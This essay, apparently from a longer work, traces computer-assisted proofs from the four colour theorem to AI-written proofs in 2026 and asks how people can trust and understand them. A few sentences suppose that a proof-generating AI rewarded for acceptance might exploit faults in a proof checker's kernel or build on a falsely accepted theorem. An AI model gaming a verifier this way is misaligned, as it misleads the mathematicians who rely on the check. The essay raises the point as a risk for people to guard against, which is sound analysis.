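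Galois's advance relied on groups of permutations of the roots. For five roots, such a group is a finite object, and defining it adds no axioms. In principle, one can expand the definitions and lemmas of Galois theory and get a longer proof in the same system. Gödel's result, by contrast, is about theorems for which no choice of definitions and lemmas in the weaker system would make the proof as short as it is in the stronger one.

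Lean's logic already allows sets of numbers, sets of those sets, and far more, so a long Lean proof can already use most of the logical strength that mathematicians ordinarily use. If such a proof can be made much shorter, it will most likely be through better lemmas and better concepts. But neither result gives a useful estimate of the length of a particular theorem's shortest proof. A computer could in principle find that length by testing every text shorter than the known proof, but there are far too many texts to test, even at a few hundred symbols. If mathematicians never find a short proof of the classification of finite simple groups, they may still be unable to tell whether none exists or they have missed the idea.

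## Earlier proofs that no one could check by hand

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four colour theorem, and mathematicians began to argue about whether a proof that nobody can check by hand counts as a proof. Most current objections to million-line proofs date from that argument.

### The four colour theorem

The four-colour theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions that share a border have different colours. Francis Guthrie asked in 1852 whether this was true. Alfred Kempe announced a proof in 1879, and it stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found a mistake in it, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026).

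The later proofs keep Kempe's plan. Suppose that some maps need a fifth colour, and take the smallest of them. It is enough to consider maps in which exactly three regions meet at each corner. For a map with F regions, Euler's formula then gives the average number of neighbours per region as

6 − 12/F.

This is less than 6, so some region has at most five neighbours. If it has three, we can merge it into one of them. The new map is smaller, so four colours are enough for it. We can then put the region back and give it a colour that none of its three neighbours has. Kempe also had recolouring tricks for regions with four and five neighbours, but the one for five doesn't always work.

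Appel and Haken got around the problem by using larger groups of regions, called configurations. They needed a list of configurations such that every map that might be a smallest counterexample contains at least one of them, and each can be removed and put back in the way just described. Their final list had 1,482 configurations, and a computer did the recolouring checks. In *Proofs Versus Experiments*, Secco and Pereira (2017) repeat Appel's account of an early talk about the proof, where people over forty could not be convinced that a proof by computer was correct, and people under forty could not be convinced that 700 pages of hand calculations were.

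In the 1980s a student, Ulrich Schmidt, checked part of the proof independently and found an error, which Appel and Haken argued did not affect the result. In 1997 another team published a simpler proof with 633 configurations, but it still relied on a program written for the purpose. Gonthier points out in *Formal Proof* (2008) that running such a program again is weak evidence, because the second run repeats any programming mistake.

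Gonthier completed a formal proof in Rocq in 2005. He wrote the recolouring check as a program inside Rocq and proved that whenever it returns "true", the configuration can safely be removed. Rocq then ran the program on the 633 configurations. Each run on one of the largest configurations covered about 20 million cases.

Gonthier first verified only part of the 1997 team's code. But anyone relying on that result would have had to trust his description of what the code was supposed to do, so he then formalized the whole theorem. To understand the final statement, a sceptic has to read about 40 lines of topology and 100 lines of axioms for the real numbers.

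Nobody has found a short proof. In March 2026 a team of six posted a new proof with 8,202 configurations, which gives a much faster method for colouring large maps. Carsten Thomassen, one of the six, told Quanta Magazine that he would still like a proof that doesn't need a computer and will never stop thinking about it.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler wrote that equal balls cannot be packed more densely than in a pyramid like a stack of oranges, which fills about 74% of space. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. Thomas (2004) reports in *Welcome to the maths lab* that the proof has 250 pages of mathematics and over 3 gigabytes of code and data.

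The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees to Hales's proof, and they gave up after four years. Their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that he was 99% certain the proof was correct, but that they could not certify it completely. "We failed," said Robert MacPherson, one of the journal's editors. Everything the referees had checked was as Hales described it, but there was too much to check. MacPherson quoted Ian Stewart's remark that Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem resembles *War and Peace*, while Hales's proof resembles a telephone directory. A careful reader is more likely to notice a flaw in a novel's plot than a wrong number in a directory, because a wrong number looks like any other.

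The journal decided to print the theoretical part. It chose to treat the computer parts of such proofs more like experiments, which referees can accept if they meet certain standards and pass consistency checks. The full proof appeared in 2006, nearly eight years after submission.

By then Hales had started Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof. The argument reduces the problem to a finite list of ways balls might surround a central ball in a counterexample, and rules out each one. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales (2024) describes the proof as 300 pages of text and three programs. One program lists the arrangements, one solves systems of linear inequalities, and one proves about a thousand nonlinear inequalities. The collaborators finished in 2014, having written about half a million lines of code in an estimated 20 years of combined work. The nonlinear inequalities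 alone took about 5,000 processor-hours to check. A second run at Radboud University gave identical results.

The formal proof differs a good deal from the one the referees saw, so Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, don't claim to have verified the 1998 proof. They corrected hundreds of small errors and a more serious one in the hardest estimate of the original. They also found a bug in the program that listed the arrangements. By luck, the 1998 calculation had never triggered it, but the bug had caused an early draft of the revised proof to miss two arrangements.

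The Flyspeck team used one proof assistant, Isabelle, to prove that the list of arrangements was complete, and another, HOL Light, for nearly everything else. They translated the completeness statement by hand and entered it in HOL Light as an assumption. Hales and colleagues call this translation their greatest vulnerability to error, although it involves no mathematical reasoning.

### The classification of finite simple groups

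People proved most of the classification of finite simple groups without a computer, but the proof is too long for one person to check. Estimates of its length range from 10,000 journal pages to tens of thousands. Solomon, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups* (2018), recalls that the proof was scattered over hundreds of articles, some of which cited articles that were never published. Referees had read the articles one at a time, and none was responsible for checking that they fitted together.

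Mathematicians announced the theorem in the early 1980s, but the proof was incomplete because one case, the quasithin groups, had never been fully worked out. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with two volumes totalling about 1,200 pages, according to *The Classification*, a page on Mark Ronan's website. They found no new groups. The page also quotes a worry that someone in the programme may have "disproved" a real group because they had no strong conviction that it existed.

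Aschbacher (2005), in *Highly complex proofs and implications of such proofs*, considers it impossible to write out a very long and complicated argument without error, and asks whether such a "proof" is really a proof. If one wrong line disqualified a proof, few long proofs would count. In practice, specialists ask whether they can repair the errors. In an extract on MacTutor, Aschbacher writes that people quickly repaired most of the gaps they found over twenty years.

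In 1982 Daniel Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon began rewriting the proof in one place, with short and clearly specified background assumptions. By 2018 they had published seven of a planned twelve volumes. Axiom formalized the whole theorem and checked it by machine in 2026, before the series was complete.

### The Boolean Pythagorean triples theorem

The numbers 3, 4 and 5 form a Pythagorean triple because 3² + 4² = 5². In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can each be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour. They also proved that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825, and therefore for all positive whole numbers.

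They turned the problem into a logical formula with one variable for each number, true for red and false for blue. Each triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, adds one clause requiring at least one of its numbers to be red and another requiring at least one to be blue. They split the problem into a million cases and used a SAT solver to show that each was impossible. This took about two days on 800 processor cores. The proof is almost 200 terabytes long, and a program took about 16,000 processor-hours to check it. Since few people could download the proof, they published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can regenerate it.

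The last step is short enough to follow. Swapping red and blue changes nothing important, so we may assume that 2,520 is red. The computer found that every valid colouring up to 7,824 then makes 5,180 and 5,865 red, and 625 and 7,800 blue. But

5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825² and 625² + 7,800² = 7,825².

The first equation requires 7,825 to be blue, and the second requires it to be red. Nobody has a comparable explanation of why the other four numbers must have those colours. Heule and colleagues say that, from a human point of view, such proofs are "a giant heap of random information".

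A person can still check that the solver was given the right formula, because the program that writes the formula has only 19 lines. Luís Cruz-Filipe and Peter Schneider-Kamp later used Rocq to prove that the formula correctly represents the mathematical problem, and a checker that had itself been proved correct confirmed that the formula has no solution.

### Tymoczko's argument

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four colour theorem had changed what mathematicians mean by proof. Philosophers call knowledge a priori if it rests on reasoning alone, and a posteriori if it rests partly on observation. Mathematics was the standard example of a priori knowledge. His argument runs as follows, with one unstated assumption added as step 4.

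1. A proof must be convincing, capable of being formalized, and surveyable, meaning that a person can take it in and check it.
2. Nobody can survey the proof of the four colour theorem, because the computer's part of it is too long to check in a lifetime.
3. Mathematicians therefore accept that part because they trust the computer, and their reasons for trusting it are empirical: how the machine works, how well it was programmed, and how it has performed before.
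4. Earlier mathematical proofs did not rest on evidence of this kind.
5. The four colour theorem is therefore the first theorem known a posteriori, by something like an experiment, and anyone who accepts it has changed the meaning of "proof".

Paul Teller (1980) rejected step 1, arguing that being surveyable helps people find out whether something is a proof but isn't part of what makes it one. If a computer uses our methods of proof, "a proof that it produced would be a proof in our old sense". A student who can't follow a professor's proof has no reason to think that it is a proof in a different sense.

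Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker (1980) rejected step 4. They agreed that trust in a calculation is partly empirical, but saw nothing new in this. Someone who works out 7,825² on paper relies on having copied the digits correctly and stayed focused. A proof that uses the result depends on empirical facts like these, whether a person or a machine did the calculation.

In *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), Tyler Burge rejected step 3. Burge distinguished what a person needs to receive information from what justifies believing it. Reading a printed proof takes working eyes, but no fact about eyes is a premise of the proof. Burge argued that people are entitled to believe an intelligible message from an apparently rational source unless they have a reason to doubt it, and that this can apply to a computer's output. On this view, a person could know the four colour theorem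 a priori through a machine.

Burge's condition matters for AI-written proofs. Training a system to get proofs accepted gives us a reason to doubt its bare claim to have proved something. That reason doesn't apply to an independent checker, which isn't rewarded for accepting a proof.

Teller's reply also leaves open how to find out whether a 17-million-line file is a proof in the old sense, since nobody can do that by reading it. Detlefsen and Luker's view is the most useful here because it replaces a question about kinds of knowledge with one about how often each method goes wrong. Secco and Pereira report a similar position from the logician Dag Prawitz, who accepts that the four colour theorem is known only a posteriori but adds that a computer's report of a proof may deserve more trust than a person's.

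### Social acceptance

In the same year as Tymoczko, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis raised a different objection. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), they argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because it has survived scrutiny and use, not because they have checked a formal derivation. Mathematicians explain the proof to colleagues, look for mistakes, simplify it, teach it, and use the theorem in other work. The three were attacking the idea of proving computer programs correct, and argued that such proofs are so long and dull that nobody would read or discuss them, so nobody should put much trust in them.

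One of their examples shows how uncertain the ordinary process can be. An American group and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same topological object. They exchanged proofs, and although each group had every reason to look for a mistake in the other's, neither could find one. A third group then produced a proof that supported the American result.

The classification also shows that wide use of a theorem can fail to reveal a gap in its proof. Mathematicians began applying the theorem in about 1980, and Aschbacher writes that they used it to settle virtually every major problem in finite group theory that had been open before then. For more than twenty years after they began, the proof lacked an argument that eventually took 1,200 pages. Using the theorem tested its consequences, so if the list had omitted a group, someone might have run into it. But the list was correct,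 so using it could not reveal that part of the proof was missing.

A machine-written proof that only machines read gets none of the discussion that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described, so by their standard it should not be credible. Other AI systems may use the theorem in their own proofs, but this is weaker evidence that it is correct than use by mathematicians. If a bug had let a false theorem through, a system building on it would get more theorems accepted. Someone would notice the mistake only if they compared a consequence with something they knew independently, such as the result of a calculation.

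The objection is weaker now that people argue about the formal statement, write rival checkers, and try to make the kernel accept invalid proofs. The kernel and the definitions in Mathlib therefore get the scrutiny that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought a formal verification could never attract. Two contradictory formal proofs also couldn't remain in a stalemate like the one in topology. If both groups had formally proved their results from the same definitions and axioms, either one proof would fail the check, or both would pass and expose a fault in the checker or the logic.

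Mathematicians have begun to rely on formal verification when deciding what to announce. *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, a blog post from September 2026, reports that Tristan Buckmaster held back one result on fluid flow because its Lean verification had not finished. The post also describes people using Lean proofs as time-stamps to claim a theorem before they have written a readable account.

When Flyspeck ended, Hales said of referees that "their opinion about the correctness of the proof no longer matters". *Is the human referee becoming expendable in mathematics?* (2014) calls this too optimistic, because checking proofs is a large part of what mathematicians do. Hales is right about the individual steps, but the Flyspeck team still asked auditors to examine the definitions, the axioms and the hand translation, and to assume malicious intent.

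### How to believe a machine-checked proof

In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998), Randy Pollack asked how you could use a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as a reason to believe the theorem if the proof were much too long to read. No such proof existed until 28 years later.

Pollack separated checking the derivation, which a short program can do, from reading the formal statement, which only a person can do. To believe the long proof, a mathematician then needs to understand only the program and the statement. Both are much shorter than the proof, and understanding them is the kind of work mathematicians already do when they read a journal.

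Pollack conceded one remaining difference from an ordinary proof read on paper, which is that to believe the result you must also believe that a physical machine ran the program correctly. This grants Tymoczko's third step, but the empirical trust now covers one short program and the computer running it, and people can test both. Buzzard (2024), in *Mathematical Reasoning and the Computer*, makes the same point about Gonthier's proof: "you can choose your level of paranoia", since anyone can add another checker or another machine.

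### One program for one theorem, or for all of them

Appel and Haken used their program only to prove the four colour theorem. If it had wrongly approved a single configuration, the proof would have been invalid, and no other result would have looked wrong and exposed the error. A proof assistant's kernel checks every theorem in a large library. Gonthier's reason for trusting a general checker is that it runs on many different inputs, so people can test it empirically. A million-line proof that has passed a well-tested kernel is therefore better checked than the four colour theorem was in 1976, although the system that generated it may have been searching for faults in the kernel, whereas Appel and Haken were not trying to fool their program.

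The table compares the four older proofs with Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

| Proof | Who devised the argument | First check of the part too long to read | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four colour theorem, 1976 | People | A program written for this theorem | Rocq, 2005 |
| Kepler conjecture, 1998 | People | Programs written for this proof, in two independent versions | HOL Light and Isabelle, 2014 |
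| Classification, early 1980s | People | Specialists, each reading a part | Lean, 2026 |
| Pythagorean triples, 2016 | People reduced it to a finite problem, and a SAT solver did the rest | A general checker for SAT proofs | A checker proved correct in Rocq |
| Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | Claude, working with Alpöge | Lean's kernel and other general checkers | Further checks of a shorter, rewritten version |

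The second column shows what AI systems have changed. Secco and Pereira use a distinction from the philosopher O. Bradley Bassler. A proof is locally surveyable if a person can check every step, and globally surveyable if a person can grasp why the steps prove the theorem. The four colour proof is only globally surveyable. Nobody can go through the 20 million cases for one large configuration, but a student can learn in an afternoon why a list of removable configurations would prove the theorem. When Alpöge released the Riemann proof, it was neither locally nor globally surveyable for anyone who had only the Lean files.

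Understanding a proof's overall plan helps people deal with errors in it, though it doesn't affect whether the proof is valid. Heawood could show exactly where Kempe's recolouring failed, and later mathematicians kept the rest of the method. Hales and his collaborators could repair the faulty estimate in the Kepler proof because they knew what the estimate was for. If a corrected kernel rejected one lemma deep inside an AI-written proof, people who didn't know the plan could not tell whether the fault was a missing detail or a fatal error. They would have to ask an AI system to repair it and then run the checks again.

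## Making an accepted proof understandable

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day of its release. McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* that Buzzard remarked soon afterwards, "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Buzzard wasn't questioning Lean's check, which established that the statement follows from the axioms. But mathematicians also hope to learn from a proof why the theorem holds, and to find in it methods for other problems and intermediate results general enough to build on.

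### Valid steps and missing reasons

Even a short proof can leave out the reason for its main step. Venkatesh's *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines* discusses a competition problem that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved. The problem is to find all positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for every sufficiently large n. Only a = b = 1 works. AlphaProof's main step was to look at remainders on division by ab + 1, and the proof is short once someone suggests that number.

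1. Let M = ab + 1, and let g be the constant greatest common divisor. M is one more than a multiple of a and of b, so it shares no factor with either. By a theorem of Euler, there is a number k such that aᵏ and bᵏ both leave remainder 1 on division by M.
2. Take a large n that is one less than a multiple of k. Then a(aⁿ + b) = aⁿ⁺¹ + ab leaves the same remainder as 1 + ab, which is M, so M divides it. Since a shares no factor with M, M divides aⁿ + b. In the same way M divides bⁿ + a, so M divides g.
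3. Now take a large n that is a multiple of k. Then aⁿ + b leaves the same remainder as 1 + b. M divides g, and g divides aⁿ + b, so M divides 1 + b. Therefore ab + 1 is at most b + 1, which gives a = 1. Swapping a and b gives b = 1.

Each step is easy to check, but the proof doesn't explain why anyone would try ab + 1. Venkatesh reached the same number by a longer route. He studied the problem one prime at a time, as number theorists habitually do, and some algebra suggested that the trouble would come from primes that divide ab + 1. Studying a problem one prime at a time also works in many other cases. AlphaProof may have tried many numbers until one helped, though Venkatesh says he doesn't know whether it did.

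He argues that mathematicians choose their concepts partly to suit human memory and intuition. For example, analysts treat functions as points in a space. If f and h are a distance 2 apart, and g is within 1 of each, then g must lie exactly halfway between them. This is obvious for points in ordinary space, but someone who wrote out the integrals would struggle to show it. A machine has different limits on memory and time, so it has less reason to prefer such concepts, and its proofs may be hard to follow even when every step is right.

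### Whether understanding is the aim

In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, William Thurston argued that the job of mathematicians is to advance human understanding of mathematics. He thought the controversy over the four colour theorem arose because people wanted to understand a proof as well as know the result, and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true.

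Thurston drew partly on his own career. As a young man he proved striking theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, but wrote them up in a way that few people could absorb. Within a few years most other mathematicians had left the subject, partly because they expected him to solve the problems that remained. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching his way of thinking, and many others went on to prove theorems of their own.

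Terence Tao (2026), a Fields medallist, described a similar danger on Mastodon on 3 September, five days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. Engineers already know from experience how well they can simulate fluids, so settling the problem would hardly change weather forecasting. The problem's main value was in the methods people would develop while working on it. He wrote that an AI solution could appear in a form that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". In a lecture at that summer's International Congress of Mathematicians, which McBurnett quotes, Tao proposed giving less credit for being first and more for "proof digestion", which includes exposition, refereeing, and finding the "right proof rather than its first proof".

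Others have found verified results useful before anyone fully understands them. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes papers of over 100 pages with five or six largely separate parts that must all fit together at the end. Taylor and his collaborators use formal verification to establish "checkpoints" so they can take bigger risks elsewhere. But people who devised an argument already know what each part is for, unlike someone who receives a million-line proof from a machine.

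The Riemann proof is a stronger example. Gary Miller's 1976 test for prime numbers is fast, but its guarantee of a correct answer depended on the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the original hypothesis to a family of related functions. Alpöge's proof proves the part of the generalized hypothesis that the test needs, so programmers can now rely on the guarantee without knowing anything about the proof. The same is true of many other theorems that mathematicians had proved by assuming the hypothesis.

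A theorem that others only need to cite is useful as soon as someone has verified it, but nobody can adapt a method to a new problem without knowing what makes it work. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that if mathematicians understood the ideas behind OpenAI's October results on 372 problems, they could do "all sorts of new things" with them. He adds that people could leave both the understanding and the applications to AI models, if they were happy to. If a model reused the ideas successfully, the practical case for human understanding would be weaker, but people would still lack the understanding Thurston wanted. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) asks whether mathematics is now close to being "solved", as many people have said of chess and Go. On Thurston's view it is not, however many questions AI systems answer.

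### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

Formalization has sometimes helped people understand a proof. In July 2019 Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist at Bonn, spent a week working out a difficult theorem almost entirely in his head. He and Dustin Clausen were building new foundations for topology, and the theorem showed that an important area of analysis would still work on those foundations. According to Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math*, he found the argument so convoluted that he couldn't be sure it was right. In December 2020 he publicly challenged Lean's users to check it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes this as a request to "validate and clarify" the proof.

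Johan Commelin led the work, which he and Scholze named the Liquid Tensor Experiment. He split the proof into parts and posted them on the Lean forum, where about a dozen mathematicians took the ones that suited them. Scholze answered their questions throughout. By the end of May 2021 they had formalized the part he was most unsure of, and they finished the whole theorem in July 2022.

The work also made the proof simpler. The original used Breen–Deligne resolutions, whose existence depends on results from another field, homotopy theory. Commelin found that a more explicit construction was enough. Scholze wrote in June 2021 that he had also learned why his own argument worked. The formalizers needed Gordan's lemma, a result about whole-number points in cones, and had to develop some convex geometry to prove it. This made him realize that the proof turns a non-convex problem about real numbers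 into a convex problem about whole numbers. Until then he hadn't understood why the proof had to go through a different number system.

These gains came from people asking what each step was for, with the author there to answer. When AI agents formalize a proof on their own, nobody has to ask, so the same benefit isn't guaranteed. Taylor similarly thinks that formalizing a theorem to Mathlib's standard gives perhaps the deepest understanding of it, because it requires finding the best statement and the most efficient proof, while he uses fully automatic formalization for quick checks.

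### Guides, maps and the top of the graph

When a proof already exists only as code, the obvious way to make it understandable is to write an explanation to accompany it. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof grew by about 100 pages between its first version on 21 November and its second a day later. The second version works through the simplest case in full and lists the published results that the Lean code uses. For Fermat's Last Theorem, people leading the human formalization project wrote such an account as a plan, which mathematicians call a blueprint. The blueprint for the first phase alone is 86 pages long, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*.

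As the Navier–Stokes paper showed, a written account may not match the code. This can happen even when both proofs are correct. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a valid proof that the diagonal entries of A² sum to at least 0 if A is a real symmetric matrix. The written proof first changes coordinates to make A diagonal. The Lean version skips that step and writes the sum as the products of each entry with its mirror image, which are all squares because A is symmetric. The Lean proof is simpler, but someone who read only the written proof would not know that.

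A map of the main lemmas covers less of the proof but gives an overview much sooner. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into 14 components and links them to 107 of the nearly 1.5 million code declarations that the theorems depend on. At this level of detail, the argument fits into a few paragraphs.

A weighted sum over the primes and their powers up to y can differ from the amount one would expect if the primes were evenly spread. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the difference never gets much larger than √y. The proof combines several differences of this kind and shows that the combination stays below a bound only slightly above √y. The bound only has to hold throughout certain long ranges, from Y to Y^1.5, for arbitrarily large Y.

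A counterexample to the hypothesis would be a zero of the Riemann zeta function with real part other than 1/2, excluding the zeros at the negative even numbers. A zero with real part 0.6, for example, would make the sum swing up and down by roughly y^0.6. For large y, these swings would exceed the ceiling, so no such zero exists. A symmetry of the zeta function pairs any counterexample with real part below 1/2 with one above 1/2, so real parts below 1/2 are ruled out too.

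Lean can check the last two steps separately, as a theorem that assumes the ceiling, and according to the map, two kernels have accepted it in that form. A reader can so learn how the ceiling implies the Riemann hypothesis and rely on the machine for the proof of the ceiling.

The same approach works for any formal proof. A reader can start with the final theorem, then read the statements of the results that its proof uses directly, then the results those use, and stop when the material gets too technical. Wherever the reader stops, Lean has checked that the theorem follows from the statements just read and that those statements are true. This can be difficult in practice. The Fermat proof, for example, has machine-generated names for its helper lemmas, and its files contain no comments because the team removed the agents' notes before releasing it.

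### Explanations written by AI

An AI system can write the missing commentary, but Lean checks only the code. During the Fermat run, a human reviewer's remark prompted a Claude agent to reread the statements in a part of the proof that the agents had just finished. The agent learned from this rereading that the agents had followed an argument Barry Mazur published in 1977, not the 1978 argument that it thought people usually cite. Anthropic published the agent's account along with other passages, and notes that it has not independently verified the mathematical claims in them.

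Some claims in an AI-written explanation are easy to test. A program can follow the proof's dependencies to check that it never uses a certain theorem. If the claim is that one lemma implies another, someone can write that implication in Lean. But no program can confirm that a certain step is the main idea, or that an analogy will help. People have to judge these claims by trying to use the explanation, for instance on a related problem.

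Tao tried something of this kind in October. The day after publishing a sketch of a new proof that Siegel zeros don't exist, he posted *An experimental AI-math challenge* (Tao, 2026). (Siegel zeros would have been an extreme type of exception to the generalized Riemann hypothesis.) He invited readers to explore the new arguments through the tenth discriminant problem, an older question closely connected with these zeros. He said he wanted to use AI to enhance human understanding rather than replace it.

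### Shorter proofs and clearer proofs

AI systems can also rewrite proofs, and here Lean does check the result. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to shorten Lean proofs written by other AI systems. The model proposes a shorter version, and Lean checks whether it still proves the theorem. Shorter proofs that pass provide the training signal, so nobody had to write example simplifications. In use, the model shortens a proof repeatedly. It cut proof length by 87% on a set of school competition problems, 57% on problems from the Putnam university competition, and 49% on an AI system's proofs for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

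Those proofs are much shorter than the Riemann proof, which had 17 million lines. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, rewrote it within five days. Rubinstein reports that they posted two editions on 25 November, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000. All six kernels in his test accepted the compact edition.

The readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one, so the shortest proof is evidently not the easiest to follow. Venkatesh has an extreme example. A group is a set with a multiplication and an inverse that satisfy a few familiar laws. William McCune used a theorem-proving program to show that a single law is enough:

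x · (y · (((z · z⁻¹) · (u · y)⁻¹) · x))⁻¹ = u.

One can easily check that this law holds in every group. The product z · z⁻¹ cancels, and (u · y)⁻¹ is y⁻¹ · u⁻¹, so the outer bracket reduces to u⁻¹ · x. Its inverse is x⁻¹ · u, and multiplying by x leaves u. But deriving the familiar laws from this one takes a machine proof of about thirty lines, and Venkatesh challenges readers to work out how any line leads to the next. He points out that splitting the lines into smaller steps would make each step easier but the proof unmanageably long.

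A simplification is better judged by whether it helps someone explain the proof. Sernau's rewriting has helped to some extent, because one of the first short accounts of the Riemann proof draws on it.

### How mathematicians read the proofs of 2026

OpenAI's September Navier–Stokes proof came with a 166-page paper. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) reports that the Lean verification took 17 hours and estimates that people would need 132,800 hours to do the same job. That figure uses an old estimate of forty hours of human work per textbook page and assumes that a research page takes twenty times as long. The paper was short enough for specialists to read, but Bastounis and colleagues showed that readers couldn't assume Lean had checked its intermediate arguments.

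Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had released related results hours earlier, for fluids acted on by a smooth outside force. They too had used AI, but Buckmaster could explain the main ideas to Tao over the phone. Tao (2026) then publicly described the strategy, which is to build a flow in stages, each time adding small, rapidly varying waves in a limited region. The existing slower motion amplifies the new waves exponentially, so that they dominate by the time the next stage begins. The new waves have almost no effect on the slower motion, which keeps the process under control. A specialist can try this strategy on other equations without reading any Lean.

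*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 20 November 2026) ranked three new AI-assisted proofs from most to least "digested". The first was a readable proof that a fluid without friction can break down even with no outside force. The second proved the same result for Navier–Stokes, where fluids do have friction. Its paper still needed professional rewriting, but the strategy was clear. The proof uses a computer to construct a flow that nearly repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then shows that an exact solution lies close to it. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis came last because it existed only in Lean.

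Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later called his figure of 250,000 pages a joke and that the written version of the proof is about 60,000 pages long. Alpöge also said he would bet that most of the material was unnecessary.

On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians attended a talk on the proof by the number theorist Jack Thorne in Cambridge (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). The next day, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that draws on the original Lean proof, Sernau's rewriting and Rubinstein's guide. The derivation needs a bound on a sum over primes, but only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. Holtz states that the paper does not derive the hardest part of that bound.

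Rubinstein's guide and the map of the proof identify the same difficulty. The guide uses thirteen unproved assumptions in place of an inequality about a sum over prime powers, and the map places the difficulty in the ceiling. Two weeks after the release, people could explain how the Riemann hypothesis follows from an estimate about primes, but none of these accounts contained a full human-readable proof of the estimate. The Lean proof derives the estimate from chains of about √x theta lifts, which are constructions that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Number theorists mainly still have to learn why this works. Torres notes that Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas.

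A readable proof can still be wrong. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that about eight hours later Vakil added a note saying that several people had found problems in the draft with the help of AI models.

### Why large proofs don't simply enter Mathlib

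If the theorems that AI systems prove on the way to a famous result were in Mathlib, other people could build on them. About two weeks after the Fermat run, Claude listed the obstacles to adding its own proof. Mathlib limits files to 1,500 lines, and over 900 of the Fermat files are longer. It requires an explanatory note on every definition and major theorem, and the Fermat files have none. Contributors must also disclose any use of language models and understand "all the content written by an AI", which nobody could honestly claim to do for the proof's 13 million lines.

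Mathlib's reviewers also want each theorem proved once, in its general form. The Fermat files prove only special cases, and they define some concepts in terms of a particular equation for a curve instead of the curve itself. The project's documentation warns against citing any of its major theorems as a formalization of the general result. The many duplicate lemmas would be another reason to reject the files.

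Even a proof that met all these rules would have to wait. In mid-2026 Mathlib had over 2,600 proposed changes open, and its contribution page suggested separate repositories for urgent projects. At the average rate people built Mathlib, writing and reviewing the Fermat proof would take about fifty years, and the readable edition of the Riemann proof about fourteen months. Shortening a proof therefore makes a real difference to whether people can ever review it.

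Whoever keeps such a proof also has to maintain it. When the team moved the Fermat proof to Lean 4.33, 5,672 of its 29,511 proof files, or 19%, needed individual repairs. At ten minutes each, the repairs would take one person about 945 hours, or nearly six months of full-time work. Many of the files were already fragile. About 11,700 of them set their own computation limits, some at 2,000 times Lean's default, while Mathlib had only five such settings. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* notes that earlier changes to Lean repeatedly forced its users to update their libraries.

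The team could leave the proof on an old version of Lean, where it would remain valid and anyone could still check it. But a project that uses a newer version couldn't import its results.

It may soon be easier to rewrite such a proof from scratch than to repair it. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that by 9 November Anthropic could do in 30 hours what had taken 11 days in August. Rewriting works well for a proof that nobody else depends on. But if people have built on its definitions, changing them would break that work, so the parts that others use still need to be general and stable.

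Claude's assessment recommends contributing only the parts that Mathlib lacked, such as the definitions and basic theory of Hecke algebras and Néron models. People would lead the work and write new versions to Mathlib's standards, using the Fermat files as a reference.
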